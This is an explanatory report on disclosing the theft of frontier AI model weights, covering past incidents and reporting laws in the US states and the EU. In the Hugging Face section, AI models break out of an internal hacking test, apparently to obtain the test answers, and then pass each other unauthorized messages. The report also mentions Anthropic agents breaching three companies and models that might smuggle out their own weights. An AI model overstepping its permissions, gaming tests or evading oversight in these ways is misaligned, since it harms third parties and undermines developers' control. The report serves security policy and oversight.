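# Whether to disclose a detected theft of a frontier AI model

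## What can be disclosed about a stolen model, and to whom?

If a company finds evidence that the weights of one of its frontier AI models have left its network, it has to decide whom to tell, when, and how much. Frontier models are those at or near the highest level of capability at the time, and weights are the numbers a model learned in training. The company can keep quiet, report to an authority in confidence, warn a few others who can act, or speak publicly, with or without naming a culprit. A government that discovers the theft through its own intelligence work faces much the same choice.

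### What the thief gets

Training a frontier model costs far more than running it. The US research organization RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The resulting weights are stored in files that may run to terabytes. To use stolen weights, a thief also needs computing power, which RAND estimated in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). The thief must also know the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, but may be able to work that out from the weights.

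The developer's controls on the model mostly stop working at that point. Sella Nevo, who directs the RAND center behind the study, explained why in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. A developer watches for abuse on its own servers, but the thief's copy runs elsewhere. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a thief can train the refusals away.

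Resetting a stolen password makes it useless, but a developer has no equivalent way to revoke stolen weights. After a theft, it can fix the vulnerability and cancel every credential, but neither step affects a copy on someone else's machines. Recovering the weights would require control of every computer that holds a copy, and nobody could be sure of having found them all. Encryption is a partial exception. If the developer encrypted the stored weights and the thief did not get the keys, the files are useless unless the encryption later fails.

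People disagree about how much a stolen copy is worth. In a short blog post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee doubts that a thief could earn much by selling public access, since the original developer has more chips and can undercut the price. Banerjee also thinks a rival would learn little from the weights alone about building the next model, and that buyers would pay less if freely downloadable models trail the frontier by only a couple of months. Banerjee sees more value in misuse, such as weapons development, and in stealing an unreleased model, which a lagging country could use to do its own AI research. Nevo goes further on misuse, arguing that if a model can help someone do something terrible, it hardly matters that its developer has a better one a few months later.

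Stealing a model's weights is different from distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. In September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distillation at scale in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens of output over millions of requests, some sent through resellers that hid who was asking. A developer can limit distillation by blocking accounts, and the agencies also advised altering answers to suspected distillers so that they gain less. Neither measure works against someone who has stolen the weights. The two are easy to confuse in public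 discussion, and RAND lists distillation among 38 ways to get at a model's weights because its study covers mimicry as well as copying.

### Four facts that may arrive months apart

Investigators want to know whether an intrusion happened, whether the intruder copied weights, who did it, and what the thief is doing with the copy. They may learn the answers in any order, and one may come long before the others. A government might recognize a model running in a foreign laboratory and only then look for the break-in.

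An intrusion does not by itself show that a model's weights were copied. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026 an unauthorized group reached Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model then in limited release, through access that Anthropic had given a contractor. The Week's *AI arms race* quotes Anthropic as confirming that it was investigating "unauthorised access" through a vendor's systems. That is a serious lapse, but querying a model on someone else's servers does not give people its weights, and the developer can revoke their access.

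Copying is harder to establish. The size of the files helps, since terabytes leaving a network are easier to spot than a single document, but a patient thief can spread the transfer out. In the SolarWinds hack, which began in 2019, attackers hid a backdoor in a software company's updates, then planted malware in more than 200 organizations. They had undetected access for about 14 months, long enough to copy a two-terabyte file by sending less than five gigabytes a day. Nevo says we know which networks the attackers entered and that they sent out very large amounts of information, but much of what they took remains unclear, partly because governments classify the details and companies play them down.

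Attribution, the judgment about who carried out an intrusion, can be wrong even when the attack is obvious. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack. Days later, OpenAI said its own models had done it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*). OpenAI reportedly took ten days to tell Hugging Face (James, 2026, *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind the hack*), and it was still investigating when it spoke publicly (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*). Anyone guessing the attacker on July 16 would probably have named a criminal gang or a foreign state.

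The developer may never find out what the thief does with the copy. Banerjee suggests training the model to respond in a recognizable way to a secret passphrase, then trying the phrase on any suspicious model that appears. This should also help distinguish a stolen copy from a distilled imitation, which would be unlikely to have picked up the phrase. But the test works only if the developer can query the suspicious model, which it can't do if a state runs its copy privately.

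A developer that confuses these facts can end up with a false statement on the record. Suppose it finds an intruder and announces on the second day that the weights are safe. Its staff know only that they have seen no sign of copying, in logs the intruder may have edited (RAND recommends hardware protection for such logs only at the second-highest of its five security levels). If a copy turns up later, the company will look as if it lied. A developer can also announce a theft without enough evidence. It might do so after a large outbound transfer, then learn a week later that an engineer had moved a backup. Or it might declare its weights stolen because a foreign model's answers resemble its own model's, when distillation would explain the resemblance equally well. Both errors are much easier to avoid if the statement marks each of the four facts as confirmed, suspected or unknown, with a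 date.

### Five options, from least to most public

If the developer stays silent, only the thief and the people who found the theft know of it. The main attraction is that the developer can still disclose whenever it likes, but by then others will have lost weeks they could have used to prepare. When the news comes out, the date the company learned of the theft probably will too. Silence has plenty of precedent. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

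In a **confidential report**, the developer tells an authority that does not publish the notice, such as a regulator or an intelligence agency, what it knows or what the law obliges it to hand over. The developer can correct the report later but cannot take back what the authority has learned, and it has limited say over what the authority does next. Confidentiality also depends on the authority's own security. On December 4, 2026, the *New York Times* reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of breaching several US agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI, though Reuters could not verify the report (*China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post). If the *Times* is right, a notice filed on a breached network might reach the thief.

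**A limited warning** goes to selected recipients who can act on the theft, such as other developers, the maker of the software the thief exploited, or allied governments. Some of them may need to know only how the thief got in, not that weights were stolen. The NSA, CISA and FBI have urged AI companies to share intelligence about distillation with one another and with cloud platforms, and a theft warning could be shared the same way. The sender can ask recipients to keep the warning confidential but cannot take it back, and each added recipient makes a leak more likely.

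**A public statement without attribution** reveals the theft to everyone and alerts the thief that the developer has noticed. Readers cannot tell whether the developer is withholding a name or does not have one. The developer can add a name or publish a correction later, though some people who read the first version will never see the correction.

**A public statement with attribution** adds an accusation, which can be stronger or weaker. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies outright but wrote only that the distillation was "likely with Chinese government awareness". Saying that a company did something, that a government knew, and that a government ordered it are three claims that each need their own evidence. An accuser can formally withdraw any of them, but by then the accused will have answered and other governments may have acted.

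A developer can combine these options, for example by reporting the theft in confidence on the first day, warning other firms within the week and going public a month later. It can nearly always make the theft more public later, but almost never less, so it has good reason to start with limited disclosure while the facts are uncertain. That reasoning does little to justify keeping disclosure limited, because the harm from delay is also permanent and falls largely on people who had no part in the decision.

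The developer does not make the choice alone, and if it opts for silence, it relies on other parties to keep quiet too. A cloud provider that rents it servers may notice the unusual traffic first. A government may have learned of the theft by spying on the thief, and may want it kept quiet to protect its sources and methods. An employee can go to a regulator or a newspaper. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) includes whistleblower reporting and protections in the strictest of the oversight schemes it outlines. The thief can also post the weights online. Banerjee thinks hackers with an ideological attachment to open software might do so, while a state probably would not, because being known to have stolen the model would harm its diplomatic relations.

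### How exposed developers are

The usual yardstick is RAND's scale of five security levels, each defined by the attackers a system could probably withstand.

| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees |
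| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and expected companies to need help from the national security community to reach it.

The leading laboratories are still well short of that level of security. The *Financial Times* reported on December 4, 2026, citing two people familiar with the matter, that they stand at or just below SL3. Reuters, in an account carried by The Jerusalem Post, could not verify this. Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' practices, as telling the *Financial Times* that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anonymous sourcing would be weak support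 on its own, but Mehta notes that Anthropic acknowledged in its August risk report that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against government-backed hackers using advanced techniques. Rosen's remedies, which include cutting systems off from outside networks and restricting what employees can access, could slow the development of new models.

An insider leak can be likely even when a company has good reason to trust each employee. Nevo calculates that if 50 employees have full access to the weights, and each has a 98 percent chance of not leaking them, the chance that nobody leaks them is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36 percent, which leaves about a 64 percent chance of a leak.

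RAND counted one certain and one possible case of a leading model leaking irreversibly, citing press reports on a Meta language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Both models surfaced online, so there was little left to decide about disclosure. Apart from those leaks, no leading developer or government appears, as of December 5, 2026, to have publicly confirmed that an intruder stole a frontier model's weights. This is weak evidence that no such theft has happened. RAND found that most intrusions by the more advanced groups go undiscovered for years, and victims who did discover a theft may have kept it secret.

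## What have AI companies disclosed about past intrusions?

There has been no confirmed theft of a frontier model, so the evidence on how a developer would behave comes from related incidents. A hacker copied research discussions from OpenAI in 2023. People leaked models from Meta and Mistral online in 2023 and 2024. Chinese companies distilled American models on a large scale, and in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The companies publicized some of these incidents within days, but OpenAI said nothing publicly about the 2023 breach until a newspaper reported it.

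### OpenAI's 2023 breach

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told employees about the breach at an all-hands meeting in April 2023 but did not tell the FBI, any other law enforcement agency or the public.

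The public learned of the 2023 OpenAI breach in July 2024 from the *New York Times*, which cited two anonymous sources. The Star also ran the article, as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted in Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach*, then confirmed that the company had told its board and employees in 2023 and had fixed the flaw.

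According to the two sources, the executives did not tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They saw no threat to national security, and so no need to tell the FBI, because as far as they knew the hacker was a private person without links to any foreign government.

Neither reason would justify keeping a theft of model weights secret. Weights are not customer information, so a company that relied on the first reason could lose its most valuable model and tell nobody. The second reason depends on correctly identifying the hacker, and OpenAI judged the hacker to be a private individual without asking the FBI, which may have known more. Even if OpenAI was right, that offered limited reassurance, because a private individual can sell stolen material to a government.

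The hacker may also have taken more than the phrase "forum posts" suggests. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, classed the stolen information as "algorithmic secrets", meaning the private insights and techniques behind a model's design and training. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) explained that such a secret can amount to a few sentences in a chat. Toner sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, but the testimony cites the *Times* for the breach and does not describe what the board heard.

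In the executives' defense, the models of 2023 were far weaker than today's. Even in 2024, Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, told the *Times* that the company's latest technology would probably not do society great harm in someone else's hands. That argument is much weaker now that models can break into other companies without anyone telling them to.

Some OpenAI employees worried at the time that China could steal the company's technology in the same way, and they questioned how seriously OpenAI took security. After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical program manager, sent the board a memo arguing, according to the *Times*, that the company was doing too little to keep its secrets from the Chinese government and other adversaries. Nothing in the article suggests that he pressed the executives to call the FBI or go public.

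OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in the spring of 2024. He said the company had accused him of leaking other information, and he argued that the dismissal was political. OpenAI said it appreciated his concerns but they had not led to his departure. Morris (2024), in *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases*, cited a report in The Information that the alleged leak was to journalists. Outsiders can't determine why he was fired, but firing him after he had raised concerns was awkward for a company that depended on its staff to keep a breach quiet.

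### Leaked weights at Meta and Mistral

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a language model, to researchers who applied for access. Within about a week someone had posted them for anyone to download, and the link spread from the message board 4chan. Meta told reporters that some people had tried to get around its approval process, and it defended its policy of sharing models with researchers. It also asked websites to take copies down.

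In January 2024, an anonymous account uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of models from Mistral, a French developer. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on social media that Miqu was an old Mistral model and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. He did not demand its removal and suggested only that the uploader might credit Mistral.

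Both companies commented after the weights had become public, when anyone with the files could have disproved a denial. They also had less to be embarrassed about than the victim of a break-in, since each had chosen to give the weights to outsiders and gave other models away for free. Their responses are therefore weak evidence of what a company would do about a theft that nobody else had noticed. Mistral's case does show that strangers can identify a model from its behavior before the developer comments.

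### Why distillation gets more publicity

AI companies have been much more forthcoming about distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The same month, OpenAI wrote to members of the House committee on competition with China that DeepSeek still appeared to be trying to distill leading American models, according to Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). Google also published findings, though Toner judged Anthropic's the most detailed of the three. The US government has since made accusations too, including one in July that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model, according to CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (2026).

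The same companies that say little about intrusions have published the names of culprits and counts of accounts in distillation cases. One likely reason is that distillation is less embarrassing. The distiller uses a service that the developer sells, and all three American companies treated the conduct as a breach of their terms of service. A company that reports distillation looks like a seller whose customers cheated, but to report that someone copied its weights, it has to admit that its own defenses failed.

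Evidence of distillation is easier to get than evidence of an intrusion, because distillers leave their questions and account details on the developer's servers, while an intruder may have erased the logs that would show what left the network. A public accusation of distillation can also help, because other developers can look for the same pattern and governments can put pressure on the companies named.

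Commercial and political interests probably play a part too. Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told a House committee that leading researchers repeatedly attributed the speed of Chinese AI progress to distillation and access to American computing power, according to remarks published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats. American developers benefit if lawmakers accept that explanation, because it makes their rivals' success look dependent on American technology. Toner was more cautious, telling senators that the public evidence leaves it unclear how much distillation helps Chinese developers, and that it would be a mistake to base policy on the view that their advances are nothing but theft.

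The 2023 breach shows that at least one leading AI company had an intrusion to report and chose not to. Outsiders can't rule out, though, that the companies have otherwise been silent because they have had few serious intrusions to report.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face provides the most detailed record of how quickly companies disclose and what they leave out at first. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described an intrusion the company had detected earlier that week. The intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face had found no tampering with the public models on its site and was still checking whether the intruder had reached customer or partner data.

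Hugging Face said it had reported the incident to law enforcement, and it advised users to replace their access tokens, the digital keys to their accounts. It said the intruder got in through a malicious dataset that ran code on its servers, and that it had closed that route. It attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system but said it did not know which model was behind it. By its estimate, using AI let it work through more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of the usual days, which probably helped it publish so soon.

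On July 21, OpenAI identified its own models as the intruders. In its first statement (OpenAI, 2026), the company said the models had broken in during an internal test of their hacking abilities, apparently to find the answers to the test. It called these findings preliminary and added much more detail over the next five weeks.

| Date | What OpenAI disclosed |
|---|---|
| July 21 | GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release" model took part. They escaped through a flaw in another company's software, which OpenAI did not name. |
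| July 28 | The pre-release model was a research prototype never meant for release. The software was Artifactory. The models had also entered four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more during other tests. |
| July 29 | CrowdStrike, a security company, was helping to check the findings. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety groups, would assess the models' behavior and publish a report. |
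| August 26 | Models had started leaving one another unauthorized messages in May. An OpenAI team had noticed some of this, and forbidden internet access, by the end of that month. |

According to the August account, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an alert on July 19 set off the investigation, staff connected the activity to Hugging Face on July 20, and OpenAI told both Hugging Face and the public on July 21. The ten-day delay that James reported matches the time from July 11, when the models first ran code on Hugging Face's servers, to July 21. The two accounts can both be right, because OpenAI took eight days to notice the activity and disclosed it two days later.

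OpenAI's first statement, on July 21, said its own security team had discovered the activity. That was accurate, but the alert came three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack. The statement also covered a single test, while the August account traced the behavior back to training runs two months earlier.

OpenAI may not have been hiding all of this in July. It says the people who led its response to an outage early that month did not know about the messages between models or understand their significance. Readers of an early statement cannot tell whether a company left something out deliberately or because its staff had not passed it on.

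OpenAI had given at least one limited warning by July 8, nearly two weeks before it said anything publicly. Before it understood how far the problem went, it told JFrog, the maker of Artifactory, about a flaw that the models had exploited. It later notified the owners of the other affected services directly. In both cases, it chose recipients who could repair something.

Fortune (2026) reported on July 24 that AI executives outside OpenAI wanted a fuller explanation of the incident, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided reporters' questions about it, saying the company was still investigating. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. It published one on August 26, the same day METR and Redwood Research published theirs.

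Anthropic disclosed a similar problem in July, saying that its own AI agents had broken into the systems of three companies during security tests. Dozens of House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic on August 10, according to *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (Rozen, 2026). They asked OpenAI how it monitored its agents during testing and whether the models had evaded its safety controls. They asked Anthropic what safety measures it had adopted since.

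OpenAI and Anthropic both replied to the lawmakers. Rep. Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who had helped lead the effort, said in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (September 2, 2026) that neither reply was as open as the lawmakers had asked. Senators from both parties sent OpenAI further questions that month, ABC News reported in *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

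The July incident does not show that OpenAI would announce a theft of its weights within two days. Whatever the reporting laws required at the time, Hugging Face had already published its notice and gone to the police. To stay silent, OpenAI would have had to count on investigators never tracing the attack to its network. OpenAI also knew for certain which models were responsible, so it ran little risk of accusing the wrong party.

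The incident had some promotional value for OpenAI because it showed how capable the company's models were. OpenAI's first statement encouraged security teams to apply for its trusted access program, which lets them use those capabilities for defense. A theft of model weights would have no such benefit for the company, which might be the only one besides the thief to know about it.

### How a hidden theft comes out

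OpenAI's 2023 breach stayed out of the press for about fifteen months after the all-hands meeting, then became public through employees. Aschenbrenner alluded to it on a podcast, and two other people (or perhaps only one, since the *Times* did not identify its sources) gave a reporter the details. OpenAI had been more open than it needed to be in telling its staff, but this also meant that many people could leak the information.

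Even a company determined to keep a theft secret can't investigate it with only a handful of people. OpenAI and Hugging Face both brought in outside specialists in July. The theft of a model would also involve lawyers, directors and whoever runs the servers, and some of those people will change jobs. Internal pressure can grow if staff believe the company is ignoring the underlying weakness, as some at OpenAI did in 2023.

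Other companies hold some of a developer's secrets and may announce a breach themselves. In April 2026, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American AI companies. Toner told senators that much of it could probably help train advanced models. The developers who bought that data had no control over Mercor's security and limited influence over what Mercor or the hackers said afterward.

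Criminal charges can also make a theft public. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied large volumes of confidential material in 2022 and 2023, much of it about the company's specialized AI chips. Google referred the case to law enforcement, and the Justice Department announced Ding's arrest in 2024. In January 2026 he became the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act, according to Toner.

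In the Ding case, a confidential report later became public on the government's schedule. A company that goes to the FBI should expect this if investigators find a suspect they can arrest. The charges can also reveal more than the company would have volunteered. A later indictment of Ding described how programs backed by the Chinese state pay researchers abroad to send their knowledge home. Prosecutors can rarely put a foreign intelligence officer on trial, so this route is much more likely to expose an employee than a state hacking team. But prosecutors do sometimes charge foreign hackers they have no hope of arresting, and the indictment itself then makes the intrusion public.

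Members of Congress have started to ask about thefts directly. On April 29, 2026, Republican senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. In the letter, which appears in Banks' *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026), they asked whether each company believed it could secure its weights against Chinese attackers and how many people had privileged access to them.

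The senators also asked each company for its policy on notifying the US government if it detected or suspected that a foreign-linked actor had copied its model weights. They asked any company without a policy to explain why. A separate question covered attempts by a company's own model to smuggle the weights out. The senators requested answers by May 26.

These were useful questions, but the senators asked what a company would do if a theft happened and not whether one had. A company could answer all nine, and describe a good notification policy, without revealing a theft it had never reported.

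In the autumn, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI for details of their defenses and data on all known attempts by hostile actors to obtain model weights illegally. The Chinese financial news site CFi.CN described the request in *美议员警告AI模型权重遭窃将威胁科技领先优势* (2026). The article called outright theft of complete weights relatively rare but gave no figures, and reliable ones seem unlikely to be available before the companies answer.

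A letter from a member of Congress is a request, so a company can decline to answer or reply in general terms. Lying is riskier, because a knowingly false statement to a congressional inquiry can be a crime. Direct questions like Khanna's make it harder for a company to stay silent about an intrusion, because it must either disclose it or refuse to answer, which invites suspicion.

Even a full answer may not reach the public, because neither the lawmakers nor the companies have to publish their correspondence. Around the time of the Grassley and Banks letters, members of Congress were also holding classified briefings with leading AI companies, according to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards*. Some lawmakers could therefore know about a theft that remains secret from everyone else, including other developers who could have used the warning.

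None of this shows how often companies manage to keep a theft secret, because nobody can count the thefts that stayed secret. Suppose the OpenAI breach is the only theft that a leading AI company detected, hid and later saw exposed. The exposure rate would be 100 percent if companies hid no other thefts and 5 percent if they hid nineteen others, but the public record would be the same in both cases.

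The known delay of fifteen months is also a poor guide to how long a breach can stay secret. AI companies have been major targets for only a few years, so a secret that will last ten could not have come out yet. Executives had also told their whole company about the breach that became public, and secrets confined to a small security team would tend to last longer. RAND's interviews about state attacks that never became public give some reason to think that attacks often stay secret, but many of those secrets belonged to governments, whose staff can go to prison for revealing them.

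Victims may not know about some thefts. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). A company that never finds an intrusion cannot decide whether to disclose it, and could honestly tell Khanna that it knows of no successful attempt.

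## When must a developer report a theft to a government?

Suppose a developer is sure that an intruder has copied the weights of its frontier model, but nobody has yet been hurt. In December 2026, California's AI law would not require the developer to report this. Similar laws in New York and Illinois, which take effect in January 2027, would not require a report either. If the developer had signed the European Union's Code of Practice, it would have five days to tell the EU's AI Office. US federal law would require a report only if the developer held certain government contracts, at least until a long-delayed rule takes effect. Securities and personal-data laws impose separate duties.

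### California's SB 53

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and it requires them to report any "critical safety incident". According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), four kinds of event qualify:

- Someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without authorization, and this causes death or bodily injury.
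- A "catastrophic risk" leads to actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The law covers "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" (exfiltration means copying them out), but only if the event "results in death or bodily injury". The developer in the test case therefore has nothing to report.

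The provision on catastrophic risk probably doesn't require a developer to report a theft. It covers an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. A frontier model must also have taken an action the law specifies, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. If a human hacker copied the weights, no model took such an action. The theft also may not count as a loss because the developer still has its own copy, even though the weights might be worth more than $1 billion and the law counts intangible property. The argument for reporting would be stronger if an AI agent had stolen the weights on its own.

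The deception provision requires no injury, so a developer might have to report that a model tricked it in order to copy out its own weights, yet, oddly, would not have to report that a foreign intelligence service took the same files.

If an event qualifies, the developer must notify the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The report must give the event's date, a short description, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer can amend the report later.

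Under SB 53, a developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The rule applies only to events that already meet the law's definition of such an incident. A theft does not meet that definition merely because the developer has good reason to think the thief is planning an attack, so the developer would have no duty under SB 53 to warn anyone.

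Suppose the developer discovers the theft on March 1, and on September 1 learns that the thief used the model in an attack that killed someone. Its report to the state would be due on September 16, more than six months after it discovered the theft. If the thief is a government running the model in private, the developer may never connect a death to its model, and the report would never come due.

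The reports are exempt from California's public-records law, though the state can pass them to lawmakers, the governor or the federal government. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also send the legislature and governor an annual summary with the companies' names removed. Removing the names may do little to hide the companies' identities, because the law covered only five companies when it passed (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI), according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*.

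All frontier developers have the same duty to report, but only large ones, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million, face a civil penalty for failing to do so. The penalty is up to $1 million per failure, which is a weak deterrent for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars training a model.

Two other parts of SB 53 could matter after a theft. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they protect unreleased weights. If a developer promises in its framework to tell the government about any theft, it could face a penalty for failing to do so. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer could therefore stay silent about the theft in the test case, but it would take a legal risk if it told the public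 that its weights were secure.

### How the harm condition got into SB 53

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required a report in the test case. According to the July 16 analysis in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the bill then covered any unauthorized access to a model's weights, or any alteration or copying of them, even if no one was hurt. The committee also obtained the 24-hour rule that month, after asking whether 15 days was too slow in an emergency. It gave the example of a developer detecting that its model had helped to make a bioweapon. Under the final law, the developer might not have to report even that until the weapon injured someone.

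The San Francisco Public Press traced the harm condition to amendments of September 5. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reanalyzed the bill on September 11 and listed the narrower definition among changes made "to address opposition concerns". The same round of changes dropped independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. The Assembly passed the bill 57 to 7 on September 12, and the Senate passed it the next day.

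Nobody has publicly taken responsibility for the change. A spokesperson for the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, told the San Francisco Public Press that the amendments came from discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic, which supported the bill, gave technical assistance, and Wiener held talks with the trade group TechNet. Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, said the governor's office helped shape the final amendments, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. Wiener's staff told the Public Press they could not say who had made particular edits.

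The purpose of the harm condition is therefore unclear. Business groups had objected publicly to other parts of the reporting rules, including the fixed 15-day deadline. In the letter the committee quoted, TechNet and two other groups argued that a company may not know all the facts by then, and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations before facing a penalty. The published excerpts contain no objection to reporting stolen weights.

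### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature originally passed a broader version of the RAISE Act in 2025. It would have required a developer to report a theft that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". A spokesperson for the bill's Senate sponsor told the Public Press that this could include events that had not yet hurt anyone. The theft of a highly capable model would probably have qualified.

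Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. In her signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She had threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The compromise adopted much of California's language but kept some of New York's own provisions.

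The final text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), keeps the reporting deadline but drops the broader definition, so theft of weights counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Hochul signed it on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Under the final act, a developer must report a critical safety incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe one has. As in California, the developer has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if the incident poses an imminent risk to life, and the reports are exempt from public-records requests. The attorney general enforces the act, and private citizens cannot sue under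 it, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

Hochul's memo also said that a developer's report on a model modified by an unaffiliated third party could describe the limits of what the developer knows, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A thief who retrains a stolen model would seem to be such a third party. The developer might know that the weights had been stolen and that someone had died, but very little about how the thief had changed the model.

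Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the law sets the same 72-hour and 24-hour reporting deadlines as New York's. The 72-hour report goes to both the attorney general and the state's emergency management and homeland security agency. According to the Daily Herald, the attorney general can seek up to $3 million per violation, which is three times California's maximum. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says most of the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the duties on safety frameworks and independent audits take effect later.

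In the test case, none of the three states would have required a report in March. All three define a critical safety incident identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, so the shorter deadlines change only when a report is due. If the developer learned of a death on September 1, it would have to notify New York and Illinois by September 4 instead of September 16.

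### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 55 requires these companies to protect their models with adequate cybersecurity. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models.

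The act alone would not settle whether the developer in the test case must report the theft. It defines a serious incident by its consequences: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition does not mention theft, though a lawyer might argue that stealing weights seriously harms the developer's property.

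Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, commit to reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of model weights, within five days of becoming aware of it. The code allows ten days after a death. Signing is voluntary, and companies can use the code to show that they comply with the EU AI Act.

A signatory is safer assuming that it must report a theft even if the theft has no further consequences. It could argue that the code builds on the act's definition of a serious incident, so such a theft doesn't count, but it would then have to explain why the code sets a separate deadline for exfiltration.

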